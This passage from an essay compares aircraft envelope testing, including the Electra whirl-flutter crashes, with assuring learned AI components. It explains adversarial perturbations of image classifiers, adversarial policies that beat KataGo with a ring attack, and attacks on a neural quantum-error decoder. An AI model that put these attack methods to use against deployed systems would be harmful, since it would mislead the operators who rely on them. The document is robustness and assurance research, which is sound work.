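The limits in a flight manual stay within what the manufacturer has shown to be safe, but part of that evidence may rest on extrapolation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.255 Out-of-trim characteristics* (2010), which applies to large aeroplanes, is an example. Trim is the setting that lets an aeroplane hold its attitude without constant force from the pilot. The rule covers what happens when the trim is wrong, for example after the trim motor has run for three seconds too long.

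The pilot must still be able to manoeuvre normally. Up to a specified speed, pulling more g must take more force on the controls. Between that speed and the highest speed demonstrated in flight tests, the direction of the force must not reverse, because a pilot who suddenly had to push to stop the nose rising further could easily overload the aeroplane.

The manufacturer can demonstrate this in flight from −1 g to 2.5 g. Alternatively, it can fly from 0 g to 2 g and extrapolate to the two ends "by an acceptable method", which leaves 1.5 g of the 3.5 g range untested. If the force comes close to reversing during the test, the manufacturer must fly from that point to the limit instead of extrapolating.

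The Department of Defense is therefore right that aviation testing relies on extrapolation, but the regulations require justification for extrapolation, as they do for calculation.

### Cliffs in physical systems

The Department's contrast also depends on physical behaviour changing smoothly, but there are many exceptions besides the speed of sound. The most familiar is a stall, in which a wing suddenly loses lift. Some aeroplanes with the tailplane on top of the fin can also enter a deep stall. At a high enough angle of attack, the slow, turbulent air behind the stalled wing covers the tailplane, and the pilot may no longer have enough control to lower the nose, even though the same control would have worked at a slightly smaller angle.

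Structures have cliffs too. A slender column with pivoted ends stays almost straight as the load on it increases, then suddenly bows sideways. The load at which this happens is approximately

P = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length. Doubling the length cuts the load to a quarter. Thin curved shells are less predictable, because slight dents can make them buckle far below the load that simple theory gives. Engineers therefore reduce the calculated load by a factor based on tests. This is a physical case in which a tiny difference in conditions has a large effect, and in which an empirical rule makes up for a weak theory.

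Sudden-onset flutter is harder to manage because testers may not know where it will begin. Kehoe considers flight near the speed of sound the most critical region, but flutter has also occurred at 55 miles per hour on home-built aircraft. Experience has not eliminated the problem, which also affected the vertical fins of the F-117 stealth fighter and the Navy's E-6.

### The Lockheed Electra

The Lockheed Electra, an airliner with four turbine-driven propellers, had a cliff in its performance envelope that nobody found before it entered service. Braniff Flight 542 lost its left wing over Texas on 29 September 1959, and Northwest Flight 710 lost its right wing over Indiana on 17 March 1960. Both planes were Electras. According to Time, 97 people died in the two accidents.

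The Northwest aeroplane was flying level at 18,000 feet and about 260 knots, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US, Near Cannelton, Indiana* (1961). That was well below the maximum cruising speed at the time, 324 knots. Until investigators understood the cause of the accident, the FAA could do little except shrink the envelope. It cut the limit to 275 knots three days after the accident and to 225 knots five days later, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*.

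Lockheed then re-examined the design at the FAA's request, with help from NASA, Boeing and Douglas. The cause was a motion called whirl mode. A spinning propeller acts as a gyroscope, so when something pushes it, it moves at right angles to the push. If turbulence tips the propeller upward, the engine mounting resists, and the propeller swings to the left. The mounting resists that too, and the propeller dips, then swings right, then rises again. Its hub moves in a circle, opposite to the direction of the propeller's rotation.

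On an undamaged Electra, the mounting was stiff and the whirl quickly died away. The whirl's natural frequency was about 5 cycles per second, well above the wing's twisting frequency of about 3.5 and its bending frequency of about 2. In a damaged mounting, the whirl could grow and do further damage, which lowered the whirl's frequency. At about 3 cycles per second, it could drive the wing's twisting and bending, which in turn strengthened the whirl. Tests showed that the motion could grow to a catastrophic level within 20 to 40 seconds.

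According to the Civil Aeronautics Board, whirl mode could not force the wing to oscillate at any speed below 120 percent of the design dive speed when the mounting had its normal stiffness of 15.9 million inch-pounds per radian, but could do so at cruising speed when the stiffness fell below about 8 million. A rough calculation is consistent with this. The frequency of a simple spring and weight varies with the square root of stiffness, so halving the stiffness would lower a frequency of 5 cycles per second to about 3.5, the frequency at which the wing twists.

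Hard landings may have caused the damage. Pilots used to older aircraft cut the power too early, which increased drag from the Electra's large propellers and reduced the airflow over its wings, so it dropped onto the runway. This sometimes broke the upper engine mount. Crews could not see the break on a walk-round inspection because the engine did not droop. The FAA's account treats a failed mount as a major cause of both accidents. The Civil Aeronautics Board was more cautious about Flight 710. It concluded that whirl mode had destroyed the wing, but said the events leading up to it were not established. Some passengers on the previous flight remembered a very hard landing, while others thought the landing was normal.

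Lockheed's original flutter tests correctly showed that an undamaged Electra was free from flutter at and above normal operating speeds, and later tests confirmed this. But flutter also depended on the stiffness of the engine mounting, which the envelope left out and no pilot could read from an instrument. Rudder reversals were a similar omission in the case of Flight 587.

### How much of the contrast survives

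The Electra is evidence that physical systems do not always behave smoothly within their limits. It also supports the usual reply that engineers can find the mechanism behind such an abrupt failure, describe it with a few variables and check for it in later designs.

Lockheed and NASA reproduced the whirl in a wind tunnel by making the outboard engine mounts on a model less stiff. Lockheed then redesigned the mounts and strengthened the wing, at a cost of $25 million, according to Time. No Electra has since had an accident caused by whirl flutter, according to the FAA. In 1964, regulators required manufacturers of new designs to consider the forces from a tilting propeller and the effects of a broken engine mount. In *Propeller-Rotor Whirl Flutter*, a review for NASA, Reed found that for ordinary rigid propellers the problem depends strongly on the stiffness of the mounting, its damping,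 and the distance from the propeller to its pivot point.

However, the theory did not prevent the accidents. Reed notes that Taylor and Browne had discovered whirl flutter by calculation in 1938, more than 20 years before the crashes. It became a practical concern only after they happened. Knowing about a mechanism helps protect later designs only if someone recognises that it applies to them.

The theory also failed to predict some effects of design changes. Reed describes a wind-tunnel model with propeller blades that could be fixed or hinged. With hinges at 13 percent of the propeller's radius from its centre, the calculated flutter speed was about two and a half times as high as with fixed blades. With the hinges at 8 percent, the model fluttered at a much lower speed than in either other arrangement, and the hub circled in the opposite direction. The calculations did not predict this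 flutter, which began only if the initial disturbance was strong enough, so a gentle test could have missed it.

The Department's claim of general smoothness is therefore too strong, but a narrower contrast with AI still holds. In many physical systems, engineers can find a measurable quantity that changes gradually before an abrupt failure, as the flutter margin does. They can also usually explain the failure well enough to look for it in the next design. For aircraft, this knowledge took decades of testing and some fatal accidents to build up, so it would be unfair to expect the same of a much younger technology. O'Connor similarly says that nobody yet knows whether AI's limits are hard to establish because of its nature, a lack of suitable instruments or a lack of experience.

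The Department's more serious claim is that failures of learned components may be scattered throughout the operating range. The Electra's failures would also have looked scattered to anyone who considered only speed and altitude, because two aeroplanes broke up in conditions in which others flew safely. Once investigators added the stiffness of the engine mounting, the failures fell into a region whose boundary engineers could calculate. The comparable test for a learned component is whether adding a few measurable variables would also group its failures into regions that testers can describe.

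## Why a small change of input can change a learned component's output sharply

Aircraft engineers can infer what happens between two test points because they know roughly how fast behaviour can change. Engineers often lack that knowledge for ordinary software. The computer scientist David Parnas explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), long before learned components were common. It is a set of eight essays he submitted when he resigned from a panel advising on computing for US missile defence.

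### Parnas's argument about ordinary software

Parnas describes several ways engineers can trust a product they have tested only in part. If continuous functions describe its behaviour, a small change in input causes a "correspondingly small" change in output, provided the parts stay within their normal operating range, which the Electra's damaged engine mounting did not. If the product has only a few possible states, testers can try them all. A computer has far too many states for that, but its hardware consists largely of copies of small circuits, and testers can check one such circuit completely.

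None of this works for software, which has a huge number of states, little repetition and behaviour that can change abruptly from one input to the next. Suppose a program stores altitude in feet as a 16-bit signed number, whose largest value is 32,767. The program may work correctly at 32,767 feet, but one foot higher the stored altitude can become −32,768. Successful tests at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 feet would not reveal this error.

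*Software Engineering*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, contrasts software with a bridge. A bridge that holds under extreme loads will also hold under small ones. As with the load on a wing, this depends on more load always being worse, which is a stronger condition than continuity. Software has no general rule about which inputs are hardest.

Others agreed that this was a serious difficulty. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) listed software reliability testing among the most controversial issues in computing. A later National Academies assessment of software dependability also linked the strong evidence that a limited number of tests can give about physical objects to the continuity of those objects.

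Parnas considered two remedies: dividing software into small, well-organised parts and analysing each one, and using mathematical logic, which can deal with discontinuous functions. He thought both helped but neither was enough, because the parts interact in more ways than a person can follow, and the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program.

### What learning adds

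Both remedies are harder to apply to a learned component. To check a part or prove it correct, someone must first write down what it should do. This is easy for the altitude program, because the stored altitude must equal the measured one. But nobody can write an exact rule that determines from millions of pixel values whether a photograph shows a truck. Developers instead use labelled examples, which don't specify what the component should do with any other photograph.

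A learned component also lacks a structure that people can review. Someone who reads the altitude program can find where its output changes sharply without running it, because the code specifies the size of the stored number. The Department of Defense says that older kinds of AI, such as expert systems, pose no new testing problem, because people wrote their rules in readable code and standard software tests apply. But it warns that the worst behaviour of learned models can be more extreme than that of traditional software.

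Repetition helps less in checking a learned network than in checking a chip. A chip repeats identical circuits, so checking one copy is informative about the others. A learned network, unlike ordinary software, also repeats the same simple operation millions of times, but its units have different parameters, and its behaviour depends on all those parameters together.

### A continuous function can still be steep

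Many networks are also continuous, so in one respect they behave better than the altitude program. A common type consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, then adds the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on. Otherwise, it passes on zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the component reports the label with the highest score.

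Such a network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive total, each score changes at a constant rate as the inputs change. When a unit switches, the rate changes, but the score does not jump.

Three units are enough to show how a continuous function can hide a failure. Let r(z) equal z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and let the score be

s(x) = r(200(x − 0.50)) − 2r(200(x − 0.51)) + r(200(x − 0.52))

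This score is zero up to x = 0.50, climbs to 2 at 0.51, returns to zero at 0.52 and stays there. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 will measure zero every time and miss the spike, even though the curve is continuous.

A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest rate of change, the L in the earlier calculation for spacing tests. In the example, L is 200, so tests 0.1 apart would need an allowance of 200 × 0.1/2 = 10 points, five times the height of the spike. Parnas's "correspondingly small" changes in output therefore require a small L as well as continuity.

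Engineers can easily calculate an upper limit on L for a network by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, L is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This limit is usually far too high to be useful, because the change that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most, and units whose output stays at zero pass none of the change on.

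The exact value is hard to find because it depends on which combinations of units can be active at once, and 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A related problem, finding the exact distance from an input to the nearest error, is NP-hard, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. This means that no known method stays fast for every large network. Researchers can still obtain proofs for some networks over limited regions of input.

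Measurements at separate points cannot establish L either, as the spike shows. According to the Department of Defense, design of experiments, the usual statistical method for choosing test conditions, has a similar limitation. It assumes that the response is continuous and that the variation at the tested points limits the errors between them, so with learned models it tends to overestimate how predictable the system is.

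Real jumps in the output occur at the last step, when the component picks the answer with the highest score. Any component that sorts photographs into trucks and other things must change its answer somewhere, so a jump is not in itself a fault. It becomes a problem when the answer changes between two photographs that look the same to a person.

### How tiny changes add up

A score can change a great deal even if no single input has much influence, because there are so many inputs. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of n inputs:

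s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose someone raises every input that has a positive weight by a small amount e, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each term then pushes the score upward, and the total rise is

e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a component 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1, and the component multiplies each one by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. If every value shifts by 0.004 in the direction that raises the score, which is about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the score rises by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 6. If the component reports a truck whenever the score is above zero, this change can turn a score of −5 into a score of 1, although a person would see no difference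 in the photograph.

If the changes are the same size but in random directions, their effects mostly cancel out. The typical total effect is 0.004 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.016, which is 388 times smaller than when the changes are coordinated. Tests with random disturbances are therefore very unlikely to show how much a coordinated change can alter the output.

This effect depends on the number of inputs. In a system with four equally weighted variables, coordinated changes have only about twice the typical effect of random ones. A network is linear within each region where the same units stay active, so small changes can add up there in the same way, even though the network is not linear overall.

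### How close the nearest errors are

The same geometry links how often a component errs when its input contains random noise to how small a deliberate change can make it err. Researchers had usually studied these separately. Ford and colleagues started with a correctly classified image and added Gaussian noise, which changes each input value by a random amount that is usually small. The standard deviation, σ, measures the spread of these amounts, and μ is the fraction of noisy versions that the component gets wrong.

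For a linear component, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is exactly

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 38.8 for σ = 0.1 and n = 150,528 inputs. A typical noisy version is thus about 167 times as far from the image as the nearest error, which is only about 0.23 away. With only three inputs, the typical noise length would be 0.17, so the nearest error would be further away than most of the noisy versions.

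The difference arises because a linear component responds to movement in only one direction. Noise of length 38.8 spreads over 150,528 directions, so it usually moves the image by about 0.1 in the direction that matters. In 1 percent of cases it moves the image 0.23 or more towards the error region, which produces the errors that the tester sees. Someone who knows the direction can produce an error with a change of length 0.23.

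More generally, for any classifier whose error rate μ in noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of the normal distribution. In the example, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an image that the component gets wrong. The bound applies to noisy images, and for the original image the formula is exact only if the component is linear.

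The bound also shows why moving errors further away is so hard. To raise the bound from 0.23 to 0.46 at the same noise level, developers would have to cut the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 1.6 in a million.

Ford and colleagues checked the linear formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they searched for the nearest error they could find and compared its distance with the noise level that gave a 1 percent error rate. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a linear model, but the agreement can be rough. For one picture of a panda, with σ at 0.08, the classifier answered "miniature poodle" for 0.1 percent of the noisy versions. From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 away, but the researchers found one at 0.189. When they allowed any wrong answer, they found one at 0.024.

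The relation also has exceptions. Special training made one handwritten-digit network less vulnerable to small deliberate changes but did not improve its performance in noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this network did not behave like a linear model.

These measurements support the Department of Defense's claim, made without data in its guidebook, that unacceptable performance can occur throughout the operating range. At least in image classifiers, errors lie very close to ordinary inputs. But the measurements also weaken the department's claim that no empirical theory predicts where failures will be. A tester can use the error rate in noise to estimate roughly how close the nearest error is, though not its direction in the 150,528-dimensional input space.

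Errors can lie close to an input without being frequent. In the worked example, the component is still right on 99 percent of noisy images, and if nobody is attacking it, it may never receive the image at distance 0.23 that it gets wrong. Its envelope could truthfully specify 99 percent accuracy in noise of that strength, but not acceptable behaviour at every point.

### Sharp changes without an attacker

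Some harmful changes happen by accident. Ford and colleagues trained an image classifier on noisy photographs and tested it on very noisy ones. The classifier was right 57 percent of the time when they added the noise directly in the computer's memory, but only 10 percent of the time on the published version of the same test. The only relevant difference was that the published images had been compressed as JPEG files, which made small changes that people could hardly see. For one photograph, the classifier's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99 percent confidence to "submarine" with 52 percent.

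Compression altered the noise only slightly, but it also removed most of the benefit of training on photographs with that kind of noise. Averaged over five strengths of noise, the training raised accuracy from 40.3 to 67.5 percent on uncompressed images, but only from 36.6 to 40.3 percent on compressed ones.

In this case a single variable, the file format, explains the difference, much as the stiffness of the engine mounting explained the Electra accidents. A tester can record the file format and an operator can control it, but it is hard to think of beforehand because it has little to do with what a photograph shows.

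Changes in the conditions of use can also have large effects. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions easily beat it. People can see this kind of change, so it would be easier to include in a written limit than a pattern of pixels.

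### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good place to test whether these weaknesses disappear as a component becomes more capable, because programs play it far better than people and each player looks for the other's mistakes. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking programs could obtain KataGo's response to any position but could not see its parameters.

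The first attacking program exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. When KataGo played without searching future moves, it passed while behind on points and lost 99.9 percent of games. Training this attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing that went into KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new attacker against the corrected version.

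The new attacker exploited a different weakness. KataGo forms a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then fails to protect the ring from capture. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

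Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to the training games since December 2022.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the result.
- They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, to find out whether the older design was to blame.

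In each case they then trained new attackers against the finished program. The last column of the table gives the defending program's search effort in visits, which are steps in its search through future moves. The December 2023 version of KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
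| Added positions, December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad exchange of stones | 91% | 512 |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training | The same separate attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
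| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped, but every defended program still lost a large share of its games to some newly trained attacker. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and with more search it also beat the separate attacker almost every time. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

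Some of the successful rings were larger or longer than others, or had a smaller group of stones inside. Human players find them all about equally easy to handle, but a version of KataGo that had learned to deal with one ring could still fail against another. Go positions differ by whole stones, so these changes are visible, unlike some changes to a photograph. Even so, KataGo's success in one position was poor evidence that it would succeed in a similar-looking one.

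Most of these failures, however, involved a ring-shaped group, which people can recognise on the board. A user of KataGo could therefore treat such positions as a prohibited region, as helicopter pilots do with some combinations of height and speed. That region would not have included the bad exchange in the first row of the table, which does not involve a ring.

### Why retraining moves the weak points

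Retraining that corrects a component's answers on certain examples can also change its answers on any other input, because many sets of parameters can fit the same examples equally well.

Suppose a component calculates ax₁ + bx₂, and the two inputs happen to be equal in every training example. The examples can then determine only the sum of a and b. If the right sum is 2, the following weights all fit the training data perfectly and would score the same on any test set in which the inputs are equal.

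| Weights (a, b) | Effect of raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | No change |
| (5, −3) | Output rises by 0.8 |
| (−3, 5) | Output falls by 0.8 |

If retraining moves the component's weights from the second row to the third, the test score stays the same but the disturbance pushes the output in the opposite direction. In a large network, far more combinations of weights give the same test score, and which one training produces can depend on the random starting values and the order of the examples. Each parameter also affects the response to many inputs, so a correction for one kind of input can change the output for others.

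Weak points can also survive retraining. The ring attack worked on several separately trained Go programs, and the original attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the vision transformer, which it had never played in training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the likely common cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same habits.

A developer therefore cannot assume that an old weakness has gone or that it is the only one left. When Lockheed stiffened the Electra's engine mountings, engineers could calculate how far the whirl frequency would be from the wing's natural frequencies. Developers usually have no such calculation for a retrained network, so testers have to look for weaknesses again. For systems that continue to learn while in use, the Department of Defense says repeat tests must cover worst-case as well as average performance.

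### How far robust training has narrowed the problem

The best-established defence is adversarial training. Developers search for small changes that make the component err, add the changed inputs to the training data with the right labels, and continue training. By 2019, researchers had published hundreds of papers on defences, but adversarial training was the only defence Ford and colleagues knew of whose results a third party had confirmed. Many of the others left the errors in place and only made them harder to find, by disrupting the slope information that search programs follow.

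Adversarial training moved errors further from ordinary images and, as the geometry requires, reduced errors in random noise. But it lowered accuracy under some other conditions, so robustness to small changes does not guarantee robustness to changes in general. On images with severely altered contrast, for example, accuracy was 85.7 percent for an ordinary classifier and 55.3 percent for an adversarially trained one.

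A more recent experiment tested a quantum computer's decoder, a program that uses measurements to work out which errors have occurred in the machine. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacking program that learned to make a neural-network decoder fail. Its attacks succeeded 91.2 percent of the time before the decoder received adversarial training, and the same attacker succeeded 16.2 percent of the time afterwards. The decoder's ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from about 96 to 94.5 percent.

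The researchers then trained a new attacker against the improved decoder. Successful attacks at the old weak point fell from 36,610 to 1,339, but most of the new attacker's successes now came from another weak point elsewhere in the input. The fall to 16.2 percent measures protection only against the old attacker, and a tester who repeated only the old attack would have missed the new weakness.

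## How average performance falls as conditions change

Most operators of a learned component want to know how often it will be right when fog comes in, the camera gets dirty or the patients come from a different hospital, since they don't face an attacker searching for its worst input. Lohn (2020) argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that neural networks are less brittle under such changes in conditions than people say.

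Lohn calls a component brittle if it works well inside some bounds and badly outside them, whereas the Department of Defense uses the word for sudden jumps in output. He argues that neural networks fit neither half of his definition, because they make too many errors inside the bounds and get worse only gradually outside them.

### Error rates inside the bounds

Lohn compares neural networks with safety integrity levels, which industries use to limit how often a safety function may fail. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four levels, which for functions that operate occasionally correspond roughly to failure rates from 1 in 10 uses at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. For functions that run continuously, the limits are in failures per hour. Aviation's limits range from about one failure in 1,000 hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical.

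In 2020, the best image classifiers gave the right label to somewhat under 90 percent of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Even with five guesses per photograph, they missed the right label for more than 1 in 100, a failure rate that meets only the lowest reliability level for occasional use.

Continuous use is far more demanding. A component that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail once in 1,000 hours, it can make only one error in 36 million images, an accuracy of 0.99999997. A classifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time would have to halve its error rate about 22 times to reach that accuracy. Lohn therefore calls this a reliability problem rather than a testing problem.

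The comparison is too harsh if taken literally, because it counts every wrong label as a system failure, even though a camera captures the same truck in many successive frames. Lohn acknowledges that the levels apply to whole systems, and that designers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts by adding a second component, letting a person intervene or keeping the system out of bad weather.

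A second component helps only if its errors are independent. If two components each independently miss one truck in 1,000, both miss the same truck once in a million. If they learned from the same data and share weak points, as several Go programs did, they could miss the same truck nearly once in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand a system's internal design.

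### Accuracy outside the bounds

Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths. He blurred them, added noise, made them darker or brighter, and covered parts of them. He then ran five networks, without retraining them, on the altered photographs.

Under one kind of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Covering many small patches of an image reduced accuracy more than covering one large patch of the same total area. Two of the networks handled changes in brightness well, while another handled noise well but brightness changes badly. Accuracy sometimes fell suddenly, so the results do not show that it generally declines gradually.

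Lohn also cites tests that compared Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, with people who transcribed the same recordings. The figures show the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly read text | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Indian accents | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6 | 31.3 |

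Both the speech recogniser and people did worse on hard recordings, but noise reduced the recogniser's performance more. This is weaker evidence of gradual decline than the image tests, because the recordings are separate collections rather than steps on one scale. The training data may also have included similar accents and noise. Lohn did not compare people with networks on images, but he cites earlier work in which people did better on most alterations.

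He excludes deliberate attacks, pointing out that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. Excluding them is reasonable for fog and snow, which do not adapt to exploit a classifier, but it limits his conclusion to conditions nobody chose in order to cause errors.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test that applies 15 types of damage, including computer-generated fog, to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. The test measures average-case performance, which is how often a classifier is right over a typical mix of damage. It does not measure worst-case performance, which is how badly a classifier does when someone picks the small change that harms it most.

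The network ResNet-50 made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet, an older network, on undamaged photographs and about 77 percent as many on damaged ones. Progress on undamaged photographs had therefore only partly carried over to damaged ones, and by one measure the newer networks lost more accuracy than AlexNet did when photographs were damaged.

### A drop with no visible cause

A tester can increase blur and fog in steps. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a change that has no such scale. They collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, drawing on the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and giving the same instructions to the people who checked the labels.

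Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, although chance could explain a difference of only about one point. Researchers might have tuned their classifiers to the old test set over the years, but then the newest classifiers should have lost the most, and they did not. The order of the classifiers hardly changed, and a simple formula described the new scores:

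new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this explanation. It attributes much of the loss on shifted test sets to a larger share of confusing images.

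This result is more troubling for a performance envelope than Lohn's curves are, because the 11-point fall came from a difference that the researchers had tried to avoid and could not have specified beforehand. No operator could have watched for it.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers and compared their accuracy on original and shifted data. They transformed each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent. On that scale, the classifiers often fell close to a straight line, whatever their design, size or amount of training, so a classifier's accuracy on the original data could help predict its accuracy on the shifted data.

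Among 790 classifiers tested on small photographs with computer-generated fog, the line accounted for 99 percent of the variation (R² = 0.990). It accounted for 98 percent on satellite images from later years.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why this happens. Suppose a linear component's score consists of a signal that favours the right answer, plus random noise. Its accuracy is Φ(z), where z is the ratio of signal to noise. If the new conditions multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ, then

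z(new) = (α/γ) × z(old)

Every linear component then lies on the same line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a component that was right 98 percent of the time drops to 92.5 percent, and one that was right 90 percent of the time drops to 81.5 percent. The new conditions can also shift the inputs in a random direction, but with many inputs this has little effect on any one component's score. If an attacker chooses the direction, the components may no longer lie on the same line.

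The model also predicts some exceptions. Ordinary random noise changes how pixel values vary together, and the line accounted for only 44 percent of the variation under such noise. The figure rose to 93 percent when Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same way as the photographs.

The line compares many components under one change of conditions, so it does not show how a single component's performance will decline as fog thickens. Developers who have tested enough older classifiers in both clear air and fog can use it to estimate a new classifier's accuracy in fog from its accuracy in clear air. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between performance under original and shifted conditions as already well known, and subtracts its effect before looking for anything else.

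### Moving a classifier to another hospital

A medical image classifier's accuracy under its original conditions can be a very poor guide to its accuracy under new ones. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue, then tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent, even among classifiers that had all scored 95 percent on the original hospitals' slides.

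In other cases the line appears across all patients but slopes the other way for a large group of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays from four hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Overall, classifiers that did better on the original data also tended to do better on the new X-rays, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of the new X-rays (77 percent), the correlation was −0.60, so classifiers that did better on the original data tended to do worse.

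An invented example with two classifiers and 1,000 patients shows how this is possible. Suppose B scored higher than A on the original data.

| Patients at the new hospital | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 750 in the large group | 600 (80%) | 585 (78%) |
| 250 others | 150 (60%) | 200 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 785 (78.5%) |

A hospital that looked only at overall performance would choose B, but three-quarters of its patients would be slightly better off with A.

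Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset by searching for X-rays that reversed the correlation, which could have produced a meaningless pattern. But the reversal also appeared in classifiers they had not used in the search, which suggests that it was real. Difficulty alone does not explain it, because subsets of the most often misdiagnosed X-rays showed almost no correlation. The researchers attribute the reversal to spurious correlations the classifiers had learned, which are associations that help on the original data but mislead elsewhere.

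The reversed group made up about half of one collection of online comments but only 6 percent of a collection of sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues did not find the effect in vision-language models, which connect images with text, when they used the models without further training. That is not good evidence that these models are safe from it, because the test images may have been in their training data, or both sets of images may have been equally unlike that data.

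These were research classifiers, not products in clinical use, but they still bear on whether a few measurable variables can group a component's failures, as the stiffness of the engine mounting did for the Electra. The X-ray subset differed from the rest in recorded features such as sex, race and certain conditions of the lung lining, but some of the differences were small. One lung-lining condition appeared in 68 percent of the subset and 61 percent of the whole, a difference that a doctor could not use to decide which patients the classifier should not assess.

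Other recent work also shows the limits of average accuracy as a guide for operators. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a fake news detector that was right 88.65 percent of the time on average, but 97 percent on military stories and 75 percent on science stories. An operator can see a story's topic. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels, and found that they failed where strong spurious correlations defined the subgroups.

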